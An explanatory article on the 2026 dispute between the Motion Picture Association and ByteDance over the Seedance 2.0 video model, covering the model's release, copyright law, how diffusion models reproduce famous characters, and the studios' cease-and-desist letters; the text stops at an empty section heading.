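# The Motion Picture Association's copyright dispute with ByteDance over Seedance 2.0

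## What is Seedance 2.0, and who is in dispute over it?

Seedance 2.0 is an AI model that makes short video clips with sound. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched it in China on 12 February 2026. The same day, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission on a massive scale. After letters from studio lawyers and months of talks, the two sides announced an agreement on 17 August 2026 on safeguards for ByteDance's video and image models. US copyright law developed to deal with people who copy films, and courts are still working out how it applies to a model that can put a famous character into a new scene at any user's request.

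### ByteDance and its products

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012. The company is based in Beijing and runs the short-video app TikTok abroad and a sister app, Douyin, in China. According to *ByteDance*, a profile by HSG, one of its investors, the company employs over 150,000 people in nearly 120 cities.

Several other ByteDance products come up repeatedly in the dispute, some under two names. Doubao is its AI assistant. Jimeng is its Chinese platform for making AI video, and Dreamina is the equivalent for users abroad. CapCut, known to Chinese users as Jianying, is a video editor. Developers can rent ByteDance's models through its cloud businesses, Volcano Engine in China and BytePlus elsewhere. Seedream is a model related to Seedance that makes still images.

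In January 2026, ByteDance and a group of investors set up a separate company, the TikTok USDS (US Data Security) Joint Venture, to operate TikTok's American business and comply with an executive order. According to the company's founding announcement, ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, while Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX hold 15 per cent each. Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* reports that ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder. The joint venture protects American users' data and decides what content to remove, and its safeguards also cover CapCut. Other US companies that ByteDance owns outright still handle advertising, marketing and e-commerce. So if an American user posts a Seedance clip on TikTok, the joint venture decides whether it stays up, although ByteDance built the model that made it.

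### The Motion Picture Association

Hollywood studios formed the MPA in 1922. It lobbies for them and campaigns against piracy. In February 2026 it had seven members: Netflix, Paramount, Amazon (through Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios), Sony, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. The members hold the rights to their films and series, so several wrote to ByteDance separately as well as through the association.

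The association now has six members. Paramount closed an $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, and the merged company took the name Skydance (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros*). The association's Asia-Pacific page, *Who We Are*, already lists Skydance in place of the two older names. The merger came after the August agreement, so Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery were separate companies throughout the events described here.

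### What the model does

A user describes a scene in words and can add up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips for the model to follow. The model returns a clip of 4 to 15 seconds at a modest resolution (480p or 720p), with dialogue, music and sound effects generated together with the picture. These figures come from *Seedance 2.0* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), the technical report by the company's research team. In its launch post, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), ByteDance promised "a substantial leap in generation quality" over version 1.5. The post, as Screen Daily quoted it in February, also described the model as "highly tailored for industrial-grade creation scenarios", which sounds like a pitch to film and advertising companies. The post now describes it as "well-suited for high-quality creation scenarios" instead.

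An outside ranking gives the boast some support. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 ranked first for text-to-video on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous clips and vote for the better one. It scored 1450 points, against 1371 for the best version of Google's Veo 3.1 and 1364 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 79-point lead means winning about 61 of every 100 comparisons, which is a clear advantage but not a huge one. The Seedance score was still preliminary, based on 2,702 votes.

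### When and where it came out

Accounts of the release date differ by five days because ByteDance opened the model in stages. ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026) reports that a limited test began on Saturday 7 February. Two days later, only a few selected users of Jimeng had access, according to PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Some accounts, including Asia Society's *China 5*, treat 7 February as the release date. ByteDance's own post dates the official launch to Thursday 12 February.

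Screen Daily named Dreamina and Doubao as the launch platforms for Seedance 2.0, whereas ByteDance Seed lists Doubao, Jimeng and Volcano Engine. ByteDance's list is the better guide, since on 16 February an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) still described the model as available only in China. Jiemian's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access* described a resale market through which people elsewhere got access, with sellers offering registered accounts and top-ups of the credits that Jimeng charges for each video.

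Clips also spread freely on social media. The one that most alarmed Hollywood came from the film-maker Ruairi Robinson, who posted on X a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting and said it came from a two-line prompt. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces the post, which is dated 11 February, a day before the launch. Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of New York in winter, so the gap may have been only hours. When the MPA complained on 12 February of what Seedance had done "in a single day", it was counting from the official launch, but testers had by then been making videos for most of a week.

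ByteDance later sold the model abroad through CapCut, Dreamina, BytePlus and outside companies. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives one outside company's price as $0.30 per second of video. At that rate, a full 15-second clip would cost $4.50.

### The dispute from February to August

On 12 February 2026, Charles Rivkin, the chairman and chief executive of the Motion Picture Association (2026), issued a statement calling on ByteDance to stop infringing at once. Disney took the first formal step in the following days, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), by sending a cease-and-desist letter about clips that used elements of Marvel and *Star Wars*. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony also sent letters. By 16 February, ByteDance had promised to "strengthen current safeguards" (AFP, *ByteDance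 vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims*, 2026). The MPA was not satisfied, and on 20 February it sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). On 17 March, two US senators, the Democrat Peter Welch and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, urged ByteDance to shut the model down, according to a release from Welch's office. On 17 August, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared aims, on safeguards for Seedance and Seedream.

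In the weeks after the letters, journalists reported that ByteDance had paused its plans for a worldwide launch. The two sides had begun talking soon after the MPA's February letter, according to the joint announcement reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). By August, ByteDance had released newer versions of both models.

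### The legal terms

A cease-and-desist letter is a lawyer's demand to stop an alleged wrong. It isn't legally binding, but if there is a lawsuit later, a company that carried on after receiving one will find it hard to plead ignorance, and wilful infringement can carry higher damages. A copyright owner who wins in a US court may choose damages on a fixed scale of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully, according to *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. For a hundred films, wilfulness raises the maximum from $3 million to $15 million.

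Copyright is a set of *exclusive rights*, things that only the owner may do or allow. U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lists the rights to copy a work, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly, along with a further right for sound recordings. Anyone other than the owner of *Top Gun* therefore needs a licence to copy the film, shoot a sequel, sell discs of it, screen it in a cinema or exhibit its frames. Violating any one of these rights is enough for infringement.

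The sequel is a *derivative work*, a new work that recasts or adapts an older one. Translations and film versions of novels are also derivative works. A derivative work has to incorporate part of the original, so a third party who films a new chapter of *The Godfather* with the Corleone family needs permission, but a scholar who writes a long commentary on *The Godfather* normally does not.

A work can infringe copyright without being an exact copy. Courts ask whether two works have *substantial similarity*, meaning similarity in the author's expression, not just the idea. Anyone may make a film about a boy who learns that he is a wizard, but a film that also gives him Harry Potter's scar, glasses, school and friends has taken expression, even if every shot is new. Substantial similarity is the term that matters most for Seedance because its users mostly want scenes that no studio ever filmed.

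*Direct infringement* means infringing copyright oneself, as a street seller does by burning copies of a film onto discs. *Secondary infringement* is liability for someone else's infringement, and American courts recognise two forms. Vicarious liability falls on anyone who profits directly from the infringement and could have stopped it, such as a cinema owner who takes a share of ticket sales while a tenant screens pirated prints. Contributory liability falls on anyone who intentionally helps, such as a software company that advertises its program as a way to get films for free.

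The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026, about five weeks after the MPA's letter. In *Cox v. Sony*, music companies had won $1 billion from an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading songs illegally. The Court unanimously threw out the verdict. The majority reasoned that a provider is not liable merely because it knows some customers infringe; it must have induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The Court drew on its 1984 ruling about the video recorder, which people could use to pirate films but also to tape a programme and watch it later. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. ByteDance's liability therefore depends largely on whether the company or the person typing the prompt counts as having made the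 copy.

*Fair use* is the main defence. It permits some copying without a licence, and judges decide each case by weighing four factors, which Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' briefings, sets out from a report by the US Copyright Office:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
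- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value

A critic who shows ten seconds of a film to discuss it has a good case on most of these, unlike someone who uploads the last half hour with a line of praise.

Copyright owners can make two different claims against a company like ByteDance. An *output claim* is that the model's videos copy protected work, such as the character Spider-Man. A *training claim* is that engineers copied existing films to train the model. Either claim can succeed without the other. A model that refused every request for Spider-Man might still have been trained on unlicensed films, and courts may decide fair use differently for the copying at each stage.

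Copyright does not protect a person's *likeness*, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. Separate laws do, and they vary from state to state. The person usually owns the rights to their likeness, while the studio usually owns the copyright in a film. Robinson's clip shows Cruise and Pitt trading punches in a scene from no existing film, so the actors may have a complaint even if the studios do not. If the same prompt had put Cruise in a recognisable *Mission: Impossible* sequence, Paramount could have objected as well.

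One of the earliest complaints about the model came from China during the closed test, and concerned both likeness and training data. Pan Tianhong, a technology blogger who goes by Tim, reported that Seedance 2.0 had produced a voice close to his own from only a photograph, along with footage resembling his company's offices. According to ECNS, he took this as confirmation that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on his company's videos. The outputs are suggestive, but ByteDance has not disclosed the model's training data.

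## How does Seedance 2.0 make video, and why do famous characters appear in it?

Seedance 2.0 starts each clip as random noise and removes the noise step by step until a video remains. The result depends on the user's prompt, any images, video or sound the user uploads, and what the model learned from its training videos. Any of these can cause a famous character to appear in the clip.

ByteDance has published little about the current model's design. Its technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, consists almost entirely of test results, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. ByteDance disclosed more about two earlier versions in *Seedance 1.0* (2025), which covers the design and the processing of training data in detail, and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), which covers the addition of sound. It presents version 2.0 as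 a development of these models, so the basic steps probably still apply, though particular numbers may have changed.

### From noise to video

Raw video is bulky, so the model works on a compressed version. An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks trained together. One shrinks a video into a short numerical code, called a *latent*, and the other rebuilds the video from that code. In Seedance 1.0, a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames holds 3,072 colour values, and the autoencoder replaces them with 48 numbers, a sixty-fourth as many. The model does the rest of its work on latents, and only the finished result is turned back into pixels. *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025) describes this two-stage approach as common in video generation.

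A second network removes the noise. To train it, engineers take the latent of a real clip, mix in random noise and have the network work out how to undo the mixing. *CineMem* (2026), a paper on longer videos with several shots, sets out a form of the method that current video models commonly use:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *x*₀ + *t* *ε*

Here *x*₀ is the clean latent, *ε* is the noise, and *t* is the share of noise in the mixture, from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0.9, the mixture is almost all noise. The network takes the mixture, *t* and a caption describing the clip, and learns to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new video, the model starts with pure noise at *t* = 1 and takes steps in the opposite direction until *t* reaches 0.

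A new video has no original to recover, though, so the network must rely on what training clips with similar captions had in common. This is much of the reason famous characters appear. Dogs in parks vary in breed and colour, so a prompt for one could produce many different dogs. But Spider-Man wears nearly the same red and blue suit, with the same web pattern and white eyes, in almost every shot. If the training captions link his name to those shots, each step that removes noise brings the picture closer to that suit, and the model does not have to look up a stored film frame.

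The caption steers the process because the denoising network is a *transformer*, the type of network behind chatbots, in which different parts of the input can influence one another. In Seedance 1.0, spatial layers relate the parts of a single frame to each other and to the caption, and temporal layers relate frames across time, which helps keep a costume the same from one moment to the next. The model first makes a 480p video, which a second diffusion model sharpens to 720p or 1080p.

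Users rarely write prompts as detailed as the captions Seedance 1.0 was trained on, so a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. ByteDance built this rewriter on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to turn short requests into long descriptions of appearance, action and camera movement. ByteDance has not publicly said whether version 2.0 has the same component, but it advertises that the new model plans camera work by itself.

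Seedance 1.5 pro was the first version to generate sound. It has two parallel branches, one for picture and one for audio, and a module that connects them so that lips match words and the sound of a blow coincides with the impact. ByteDance claims that version 2.0 moves from synchronised to "unified" generation of picture and sound, but does not explain the difference in any detail.

Uploaded images are handled by a different mechanism. Seedance 1.0 places clean frames alongside the noisy ones and adds a mask that marks which frames the model must follow. Version 2.0 accepts many more references, and the user can specify what each one is for. In one of ByteDance's example prompts, the first image supplies the shooting script, the second the character, the third the scene and the fourth the props. The user can also have the model take only the movement from a video, or only the voice from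 an audio clip.

### How well it follows instructions

ByteDance tested the model on SeedVideoBench 2.0, a benchmark it built with media industry experts. Automated tools measured qualities such as motion stability, while experts judged others, such as aesthetics, without knowing which model had made each clip. On videos made from text alone, Seedance 2.0 averaged 3.75 out of 5 for motion. Kling 3.0, from the Chinese rival Kuaishou, came second with 3.10. About 98 per cent of Seedance's clips scored at least 3 for motion, but only about 10 per cent scored 5.

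Seedance's results with reference inputs were more modest. It scored 3.03 out of 5 for matching the references, against 2.37 for Kling 3.0. It did worse than Google's Veo 3.1 at extending an existing clip, scoring 1.93 out of 3 for following the task, against Veo's 2.78. ByteDance designed the test and chose the evaluators, so the scores are better evidence of the model's relative strengths than of its lead over competitors.

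The public votes on Arena are more independent. Seedance also led there on videos that start from an image, 29 points ahead of Grok Imagine, the video generator from Elon Musk's xAI. Under the usual formula, that means Seedance would win about 54 of every 100 comparisons between the two. Its lead was larger on videos made from text alone.

The technical report *Seedance 2.0* makes a claim that bears directly on the dispute, crediting the model with "more accurate results for well-known IP references" in video-editing tests. "IP" stands for intellectual property, and in the Chinese entertainment business it usually means a franchise or a character. ByteDance's evaluators had evidently tried the model on famous properties and counted accuracy as a merit. The report does not name the properties or state whether anyone had licensed them, and the accuracy could have come from training or from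 pictures that the evaluators uploaded. The claim is still an odd one to promote, because the report cites rankings from April, two months after the studios' letters.

### Four ways for a character to reach the screen

Sometimes a famous character appears even though the user didn't ask for it. For example, a user who requests a video-game plumber may get someone who looks like Nintendo's Mario. The user supplied only an idea, and the model added the cap, moustache and overalls, which it learned from videos that ByteDance chose. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) discusses the plumber example and cites research from 2024 in which image models drew recognisable characters from generic or indirect prompts. The models kept a character's defining features across different poses, styles and scenes without reproducing any particular training image.

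More often the user types the character's name. The user has then chosen the character, but the name "Spider-Man" doesn't describe the suit's design, which comes entirely from the model. This makes it hard to attribute the copying to either the user or ByteDance alone.

A user can also describe a character without naming it, such as a teenage wizard with round glasses and a scar on his forehead. The user then supplies part of the expression and the model adds the rest, perhaps including a uniform and castle that the prompt didn't mention. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) describes two early studies of this, one covering six characters and the other 50. In the first, human judges found that models still produced the characters from descriptions. The new benchmark covers 201 protected entities of five kinds and fourteen text-to-image models. It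 tests still images, so its results would apply to video only by analogy.

Finally, the user can upload a picture of the character for the model to animate. The picture supplies the visible design, but rarely everything a moving scene needs. If it shows Darth Vader from the front, the model has to generate the back of the cape, the walk and perhaps the voice, and it may draw on its training for all of them. Film-makers routinely animate still frames this way, but researchers have paid the practice little attention, according to *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026).

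A user can combine these routes by uploading one character and naming another. A filter that blocks names will not stop a good description, and filtering both names and descriptions will not stop an upload.

### Resemblance and near-exact copying

Researchers use the term *memorisation* for a model's ability to reproduce particular items from its training data. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* summarises two 2023 studies that showed memorisation in image models. Carlini and colleagues extracted nearly exact copies of training images, and Somepalli and colleagues found that a small but real share of generated images replicated training images in whole or in part.

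*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) examines how models come to memorise particular images and clips, using versions saved during training. Early outputs look like anything the model might have made before. Later ones share the target's general content but vary in detail, and with more training they nearly match it. The video experiments used CogVideoX-2b, a model that anyone can download, and single clips of subjects such as breaking waves, an octopus and a spinning top. In image-editing tests, a memorised face gradually replaced the face of the person in the edit, which shows that training can sometimes override what a user supplies.

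These are laboratory conditions, with far more training on one clip than a commercial model would normally get. A model with a vast training collection probably trains on most clips only a few times, which favours general resemblance over exact copying. Seedance 1.0's data processing also works against exact copying. Its engineers grouped clips that looked alike and kept only the best one from each group, partly to stop the model from fitting too closely to repeated material. That should reduce the number of reposts of a famous scene, but it does much less to reduce footage of a famous character, because a hundred different scenes with Iron Man are not duplicates of each other.

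Infringement does not require an exact copy, so a low rate of exact copying would do little to protect ByteDance. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a training set that shows a character only standing up. If a model trained on it generates an image of the character dancing, that image matches no training image but may still infringe.

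### What the two-line prompt could have contained

Ruairi Robinson's clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt shows how hard it can be to tell these routes apart from outside. Robinson introduced it as "a 2 line prompt in seedance 2", according to Kotaku (2026). The 15-second clip is set on a rooftop in a ruined city and has moving cameras, background noise and an argument about the killing of Jeffrey Epstein.

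Trabucchi's *The (fake) video that makes Hollywood tremble* quotes dialogue that comes to about 28 words in English. If Robinson's two-line prompt included that dialogue, it had little room for the actors' names and the setting, let alone the choreography and camera angles, so something else must have supplied those details. The model itself may have done so, using a rewriter like the one in Seedance 1.0 to expand the two lines into a full scene description.

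Uploaded footage is another possible explanation. Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, reported finding a green-screen video on Seedance's website of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. He wrote that ByteDance had used it in a demonstration of an anime-style fight. Peterson suspected that the input had been two lines of text, the stunt footage and pictures of the actors' faces, in which case the claim of a two-line prompt could be literally true but very misleading.

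Reporters did not settle the matter. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked* found Peterson's side-by-side comparison convincing but could not locate the stunt footage on the Seedance site, where several links were broken. No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* says instead that the clip came from a Chinese company and Robinson only posted it. Robinson's sentence fits that account too, because it leaves open who typed the prompt. The No Film School article also rejects the idea that someone pasted famous faces onto stuntmen.

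The missed punches are weaker evidence than they seem that the fight was not purely generated. Peterson argued that a purely generated fight would show clear hits, whereas none of the punches land here, as in a staged fight. But a model trained on films would have learned from thousands of staged fights in which the punches miss. Robinson's other versions are stronger evidence. ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) reports that they changed the dialogue, the characters' details and the camera angles while keeping the setting and the core choreography. Text alone would normally produce a different fight each time, since every run begins from new noise, so the repeated moves suggest a video reference. That reference could be the stunt footage or the first generated clip, because Seedance 2.0 can replace the characters in a video without changing the action. Such editing would also explain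 the versions that RTÉ (2026) describes, in which the actors face zombie ninjas and robots.

At least some of the clips seem likely to have been made with an uploaded video, though Peterson's match still needs confirmation. If the user entered only text, they gave two names and some dialogue, and the model generated the faces, the voices and the fight in the 15-second clip. If they uploaded video, the stunt performers provided the fight and the user may have provided the faces, so the model mainly combined other people's material.

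### What is known about the training data

In its launch post for Seedance 2.0, ByteDance credits the model's "extensive world knowledge" but doesn't say where that knowledge came from. Its closest explanation concerns the first version of Seedance, for which it claimed to prioritise "ethically and legally sourced content from diverse public and licensed repositories". "Public" could mean works whose copyright has expired, or anything people can watch without paying, including film trailers on YouTube that are still under copyright. ByteDance wanted a wide range of genres, such as documentary and animation, but in that passage it didn't name any repository or say what share of the material was licensed.

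How ByteDance processed the data is better documented. Its engineers cut long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds and removed anything blurry, shaky or badly composed, along with pornography and explicit violence. Professional films would do well under such a quality filter, if they were in the collection. The engineers also detected logos, watermarks and subtitles and cropped the frames to leave them out, because these can "introduce noise or bias". That reason is technically sensible, but the cropping also removes marks that could identify a clip's owner, so the absence of a studio's logo from Seedance's videos is no evidence of where the training clips came from.

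That leaves the outputs as evidence. Anyone can test the model by typing only a character's name, which rules out uploads and detailed descriptions as the source of the character's appearance. If the right costume appears, the model has almost certainly learned from depictions of that character. Those depictions may have come from the studio's films, but they could also have come from fan videos, toy advertisements or people in costume.

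*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) demonstrates the problem using CommonCanvas-XL-C, an image model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. The model still drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man, from prompts as short as "Spider Man". The paper says the training images contain no copyrighted imagery of such characters, but it also prints an example from the dataset for at least three of the four, so the characters must have been there in some form, perhaps as costumes or toys. A photographer can license a photograph of someone dressed as Darth Vader, but not the rights to the character. The paper shows two selected outputs per character, generated at settings that push the image hard towards the prompt, so it proves that this can happen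 but not how often.

A good likeness of Spider-Man is weak evidence that ByteDance trained Seedance on Marvel's films. A shot that closely matched the framing, movement and cuts of a particular scene would be much stronger evidence, provided that nobody had uploaded the scene. The blogger Pan Tianhong, who recognised his own voice and offices during the closed test, has better evidence that ByteDance trained on his videos than Marvel has for its films, because far fewer videos show his offices than show Spider-Man. But other people may have reposted his company's videos, and ByteDance could have collected those copies instead of the originals.

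Statistical tests may eventually narrow this down. *VidLeaks* (2026) proposes two signals for deciding whether a particular video was in a model's training set. For one, the tester runs the same prompt many times, scores how steady the background stays from frame to frame in each clip, and checks how much the scores vary between runs. The scores varied less for videos in the training set. This test needs only the generated clips, and at the $0.30 per second that one outside company charges for Seedance 2.0, ten four-second clips would cost $12. Knowing how much variation to expect is harder, because a studio would need comparable videos that it knew ByteDance had not used. Since ByteDance keeps its training data secret, the safest choice would be footage that was still unreleased when the model was trained.

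## What did the Motion Picture Association and the studios accuse ByteDance of?

In February 2026, the MPA and five of its member studios complained that Seedance 2.0 produced videos of the studios' characters, that ByteDance had trained the model on their films and series without permission, and that it had released the model without technical safeguards to block such videos. ByteDance promised better safeguards but described the problem as misuse by users. Apart from the MPA's first public statement, the accusations come from private letters, which journalists obtained and quoted in part.

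### From viral clips to legal letters

The clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting drew most of the attention, but users made many others in the days around the launch. Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood* reported that one showed Bryan Cranston as Walter White from *Breaking Bad*. Davies's *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* describes made-up endings for *Game of Thrones* and a fight between Marvel's Thanos and DC's Superman. Some clips drew millions of views, according to AFP.

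Charles Rivkin issued a three-sentence statement for the Motion Picture Association on 12 February. He accused ByteDance of using American works without permission and of launching a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement". He named no film or character and didn't mention training, although No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement* later described the statement as a call to end unlicensed training. The MPA's own page gives the date as Thursday 12 February, but the Associated Press report that Fortune ran on Monday 16 February places the statement on "Tuesday", which would be two days before the service launched.

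Disney's letter followed on Friday 13 February, the day after the launch. David Singer, an outside lawyer for the company, wrote to ByteDance's global general counsel, John Rogovin. Axios, which obtained a copy, reported in *Scoop* that Singer accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters". He claimed that ByteDance was copying and distributing the characters and making derivative works from them, which are exclusive rights of a copyright owner. He also objected to the use of Disney's works in training.

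Singer called the infringement "willful" and said it happened "over Disney's well-publicized objections". He presumably meant Disney's objections to other AI companies. Disney and NBCUniversal had sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 and later joined Warner Bros. Discovery in suing MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Disney had also had some success with letters alone. According to Axios, the chatbot company Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters after receiving one, and Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-made videos after another. A letter to ByteDance was therefore an easy first step with a reasonable chance of working.

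Paramount sent its letter on Saturday 14 February. Gabriel Miller, its head of intellectual property, addressed it to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to MediaNews4U (2026). Paramount complained about Seedream as well as Seedance, so from the first weekend the dispute also covered still images. TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* quotes the studio's lawyers calling it "self-evident" that ByteDance had used Paramount's works in training. In other words, they inferred the training from the model's output.

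ByteDance first replied publicly on Sunday 15 February. In a statement to AFP, it said it respected intellectual property rights and was strengthening its safeguards to prevent "unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness by users". It made a similar promise to the BBC but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026).

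Despite ByteDance's promise, Warner Bros. Discovery and Netflix both sent letters on Tuesday 17 February. In Warner's letter, Wayne Smith, a senior legal executive at the studio, told Rogovin, a former general counsel of Warner Bros., that ByteDance was infringing "the very same properties you spent many years protecting". TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’* also quotes Smith asking why ByteDance had launched without guardrails if it could add them so quickly. Smith described a pattern in which AI companies infringe first to attract attention and add safeguards once lawyers get involved. Still, he called ByteDance's promise "a promising indication" that the two companies could settle the matter between themselves.

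Netflix's director of litigation, Mindy LeMoine, called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine" and threatened "immediate litigation", which no other studio had done openly, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. She gave ByteDance three business days to respond, until Friday 20 February. She also rejected a fair use defence in advance, arguing that ByteDance was using Netflix's works to build "a competing commercial product", according to alto.ad's *Netflix Issues Cease-and-Desist to ByteDance Over TikTok AI Video Tool*, a second-hand summary that credits the trade publication Deadline.

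On Wednesday 18 February, Sony became the fifth studio to write to ByteDance. Sony's general counsel, Jill Ratner, concluded from the "complete lack of observable copyright guardrails at launch" that ByteDance had infringed wilfully, according to Lokmat Times' *Sony Pictures joins protest against Seedance 2.0*. She had seen ByteDance's promise, but wrote that Sony would not accept "delayed or half-baked measures", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*.

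The MPA sent its own letter to Rogovin on 20 February, the day Netflix's deadline expired. It called the letter a "collective industry response", according to The Decoder. The association complained that Seedance "closely replicates distinctive characters" from its members' works, and attached examples. It told ByteDance that it needed "far more than general statements" and asked the company to confirm in writing by 27 February what specific steps it had taken, Axios reported.

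### What each letter covered

Press reports give more detail on some letters than on others. The list of Warner works below includes two franchises reported in The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters*, and Warner's demands come from a news summary, Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit*.

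| Date | Sender | Works or characters at issue | Complaints | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Disney | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu ("Baby Yoda"), Peter Griffin of *Family Guy* | Outputs, training | Stop users from making and sharing videos of its characters |
| 14 February | Paramount | *The Godfather*, *Star Trek*, *South Park*, *Dora the Explorer*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* | Outputs, training | Stop using its works in training and outputs; take down infringing material |
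| 17 February | Warner Bros. Discovery | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones*, *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings* | Outputs, training, missing guardrails | Stop training on its works; identify the datasets; block the sharing of infringing clips |
| 17 February | Netflix | *Stranger Things*, *KPop Demon Hunters*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton* | Outputs, training | Block such outputs; delete its works from the training data; remove clips and list infringements; cut off outside companies' access |
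| 18 February | Sony | *Breaking Bad*, the animated *Spider-Verse* films | Outputs, training, missing guardrails | Remove its works from the training data; add effective guardrails |
| 20 February | MPA | Well-known works of its members | Outputs, training, missing guardrails | Confirm in writing, by 27 February, the specific steps taken |

Spider-Man comes up in two of the letters because Disney owns Marvel, which created the character, and Sony makes many of the films about him. Both studios could therefore complain about the same Seedance clip of Spider-Man.

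The demands about training would have been the hardest to meet. Deleting a film from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, so ByteDance would have had to retrain Seedance without the studios' works or use filters to hide what the model had learned. Warner's demand that ByteDance identify its datasets was easier to meet and perhaps more valuable to the studios, which would normally need a lawsuit to force ByteDance to reveal any of its training data. The MPA asked for an account of the steps ByteDance had taken, which ByteDance could give without admitting anything about training.

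Universal and Amazon don't appear to have sent their own letters. Axios named only five studios when it reported the MPA's letter on 20 February, and Atlas Cloud's *Five Studios, Two Senators, One Target* still counted five about five months after the launch. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* mentions six studios without naming them, but its count may include the MPA's letter. Universal and Amazon were both MPA members, so the MPA was writing on their behalf too. Universal probably didn't approve of such videos, since its parent company was already suing Midjourney and MiniMax.

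### Whose infringement was it?

ByteDance's promise to prevent unauthorised use "by users" implied that some customers had misused its tool. Warner's Wayne Smith had already rejected this description. He wrote that users were not "at the root cause", because Seedance came "pre-loaded" with Warner's characters, which he called "a deliberate design choice by ByteDance".

The MPA went further in its letter. In the passages that Davies quotes, it accused ByteDance itself of training the model on studio works without consent, releasing it without guardrails and, "by its own conduct", copying and distributing infringing material. It also called the infringement "a feature, not a bug", accusing the company of intending it.

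The MPA had a legal reason to insist on this, because a direct infringement claim does not have to meet the stricter test that *Cox v. Sony* later set for contributory liability. The training claim does not depend on anything users did, so even if a court blamed them for every Spider-Man clip, ByteDance could still be liable for any films it had copied to build the model.

ByteDance's description is accurate but incomplete. Users did choose the characters, and nobody has suggested that Seedance made the Cruise and Pitt fight unprompted. But the phrase "by users" omits the model's role, and when a user types only a character's name, the model generates most of what appears in the video.

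The MPA's claim about intent needs more evidence than the presence of famous characters. A model trained on a large, varied collection of videos would probably learn some of them whether or not its makers wanted it to. A missing filter doesn't prove intent either, since a company in a hurry might also leave it out. Netflix made a more specific allegation. LeMoine wrote that ByteDance had promoted *Bridgerton*-style videos with the tag #Bridgerton on its own official accounts, including that of BytePlus, its cloud business outside China. If she was right, ByteDance was using a studio's series to advertise its model and could hardly blame users for those posts. But the allegation concerns only one series, and a marketing employee who chose a hashtag may not have known how engineers trained the model.

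Smith's point about timing is weaker than it first appears, because when he wrote that ByteDance could add guardrails "quickly and easily", the company had only promised them. Nobody yet knew whether they would work, particularly against prompts that described a character without naming it or used an uploaded picture. Smith could still fairly ask why ByteDance had not at least blocked characters' names before the launch.

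### How strong were the examples?

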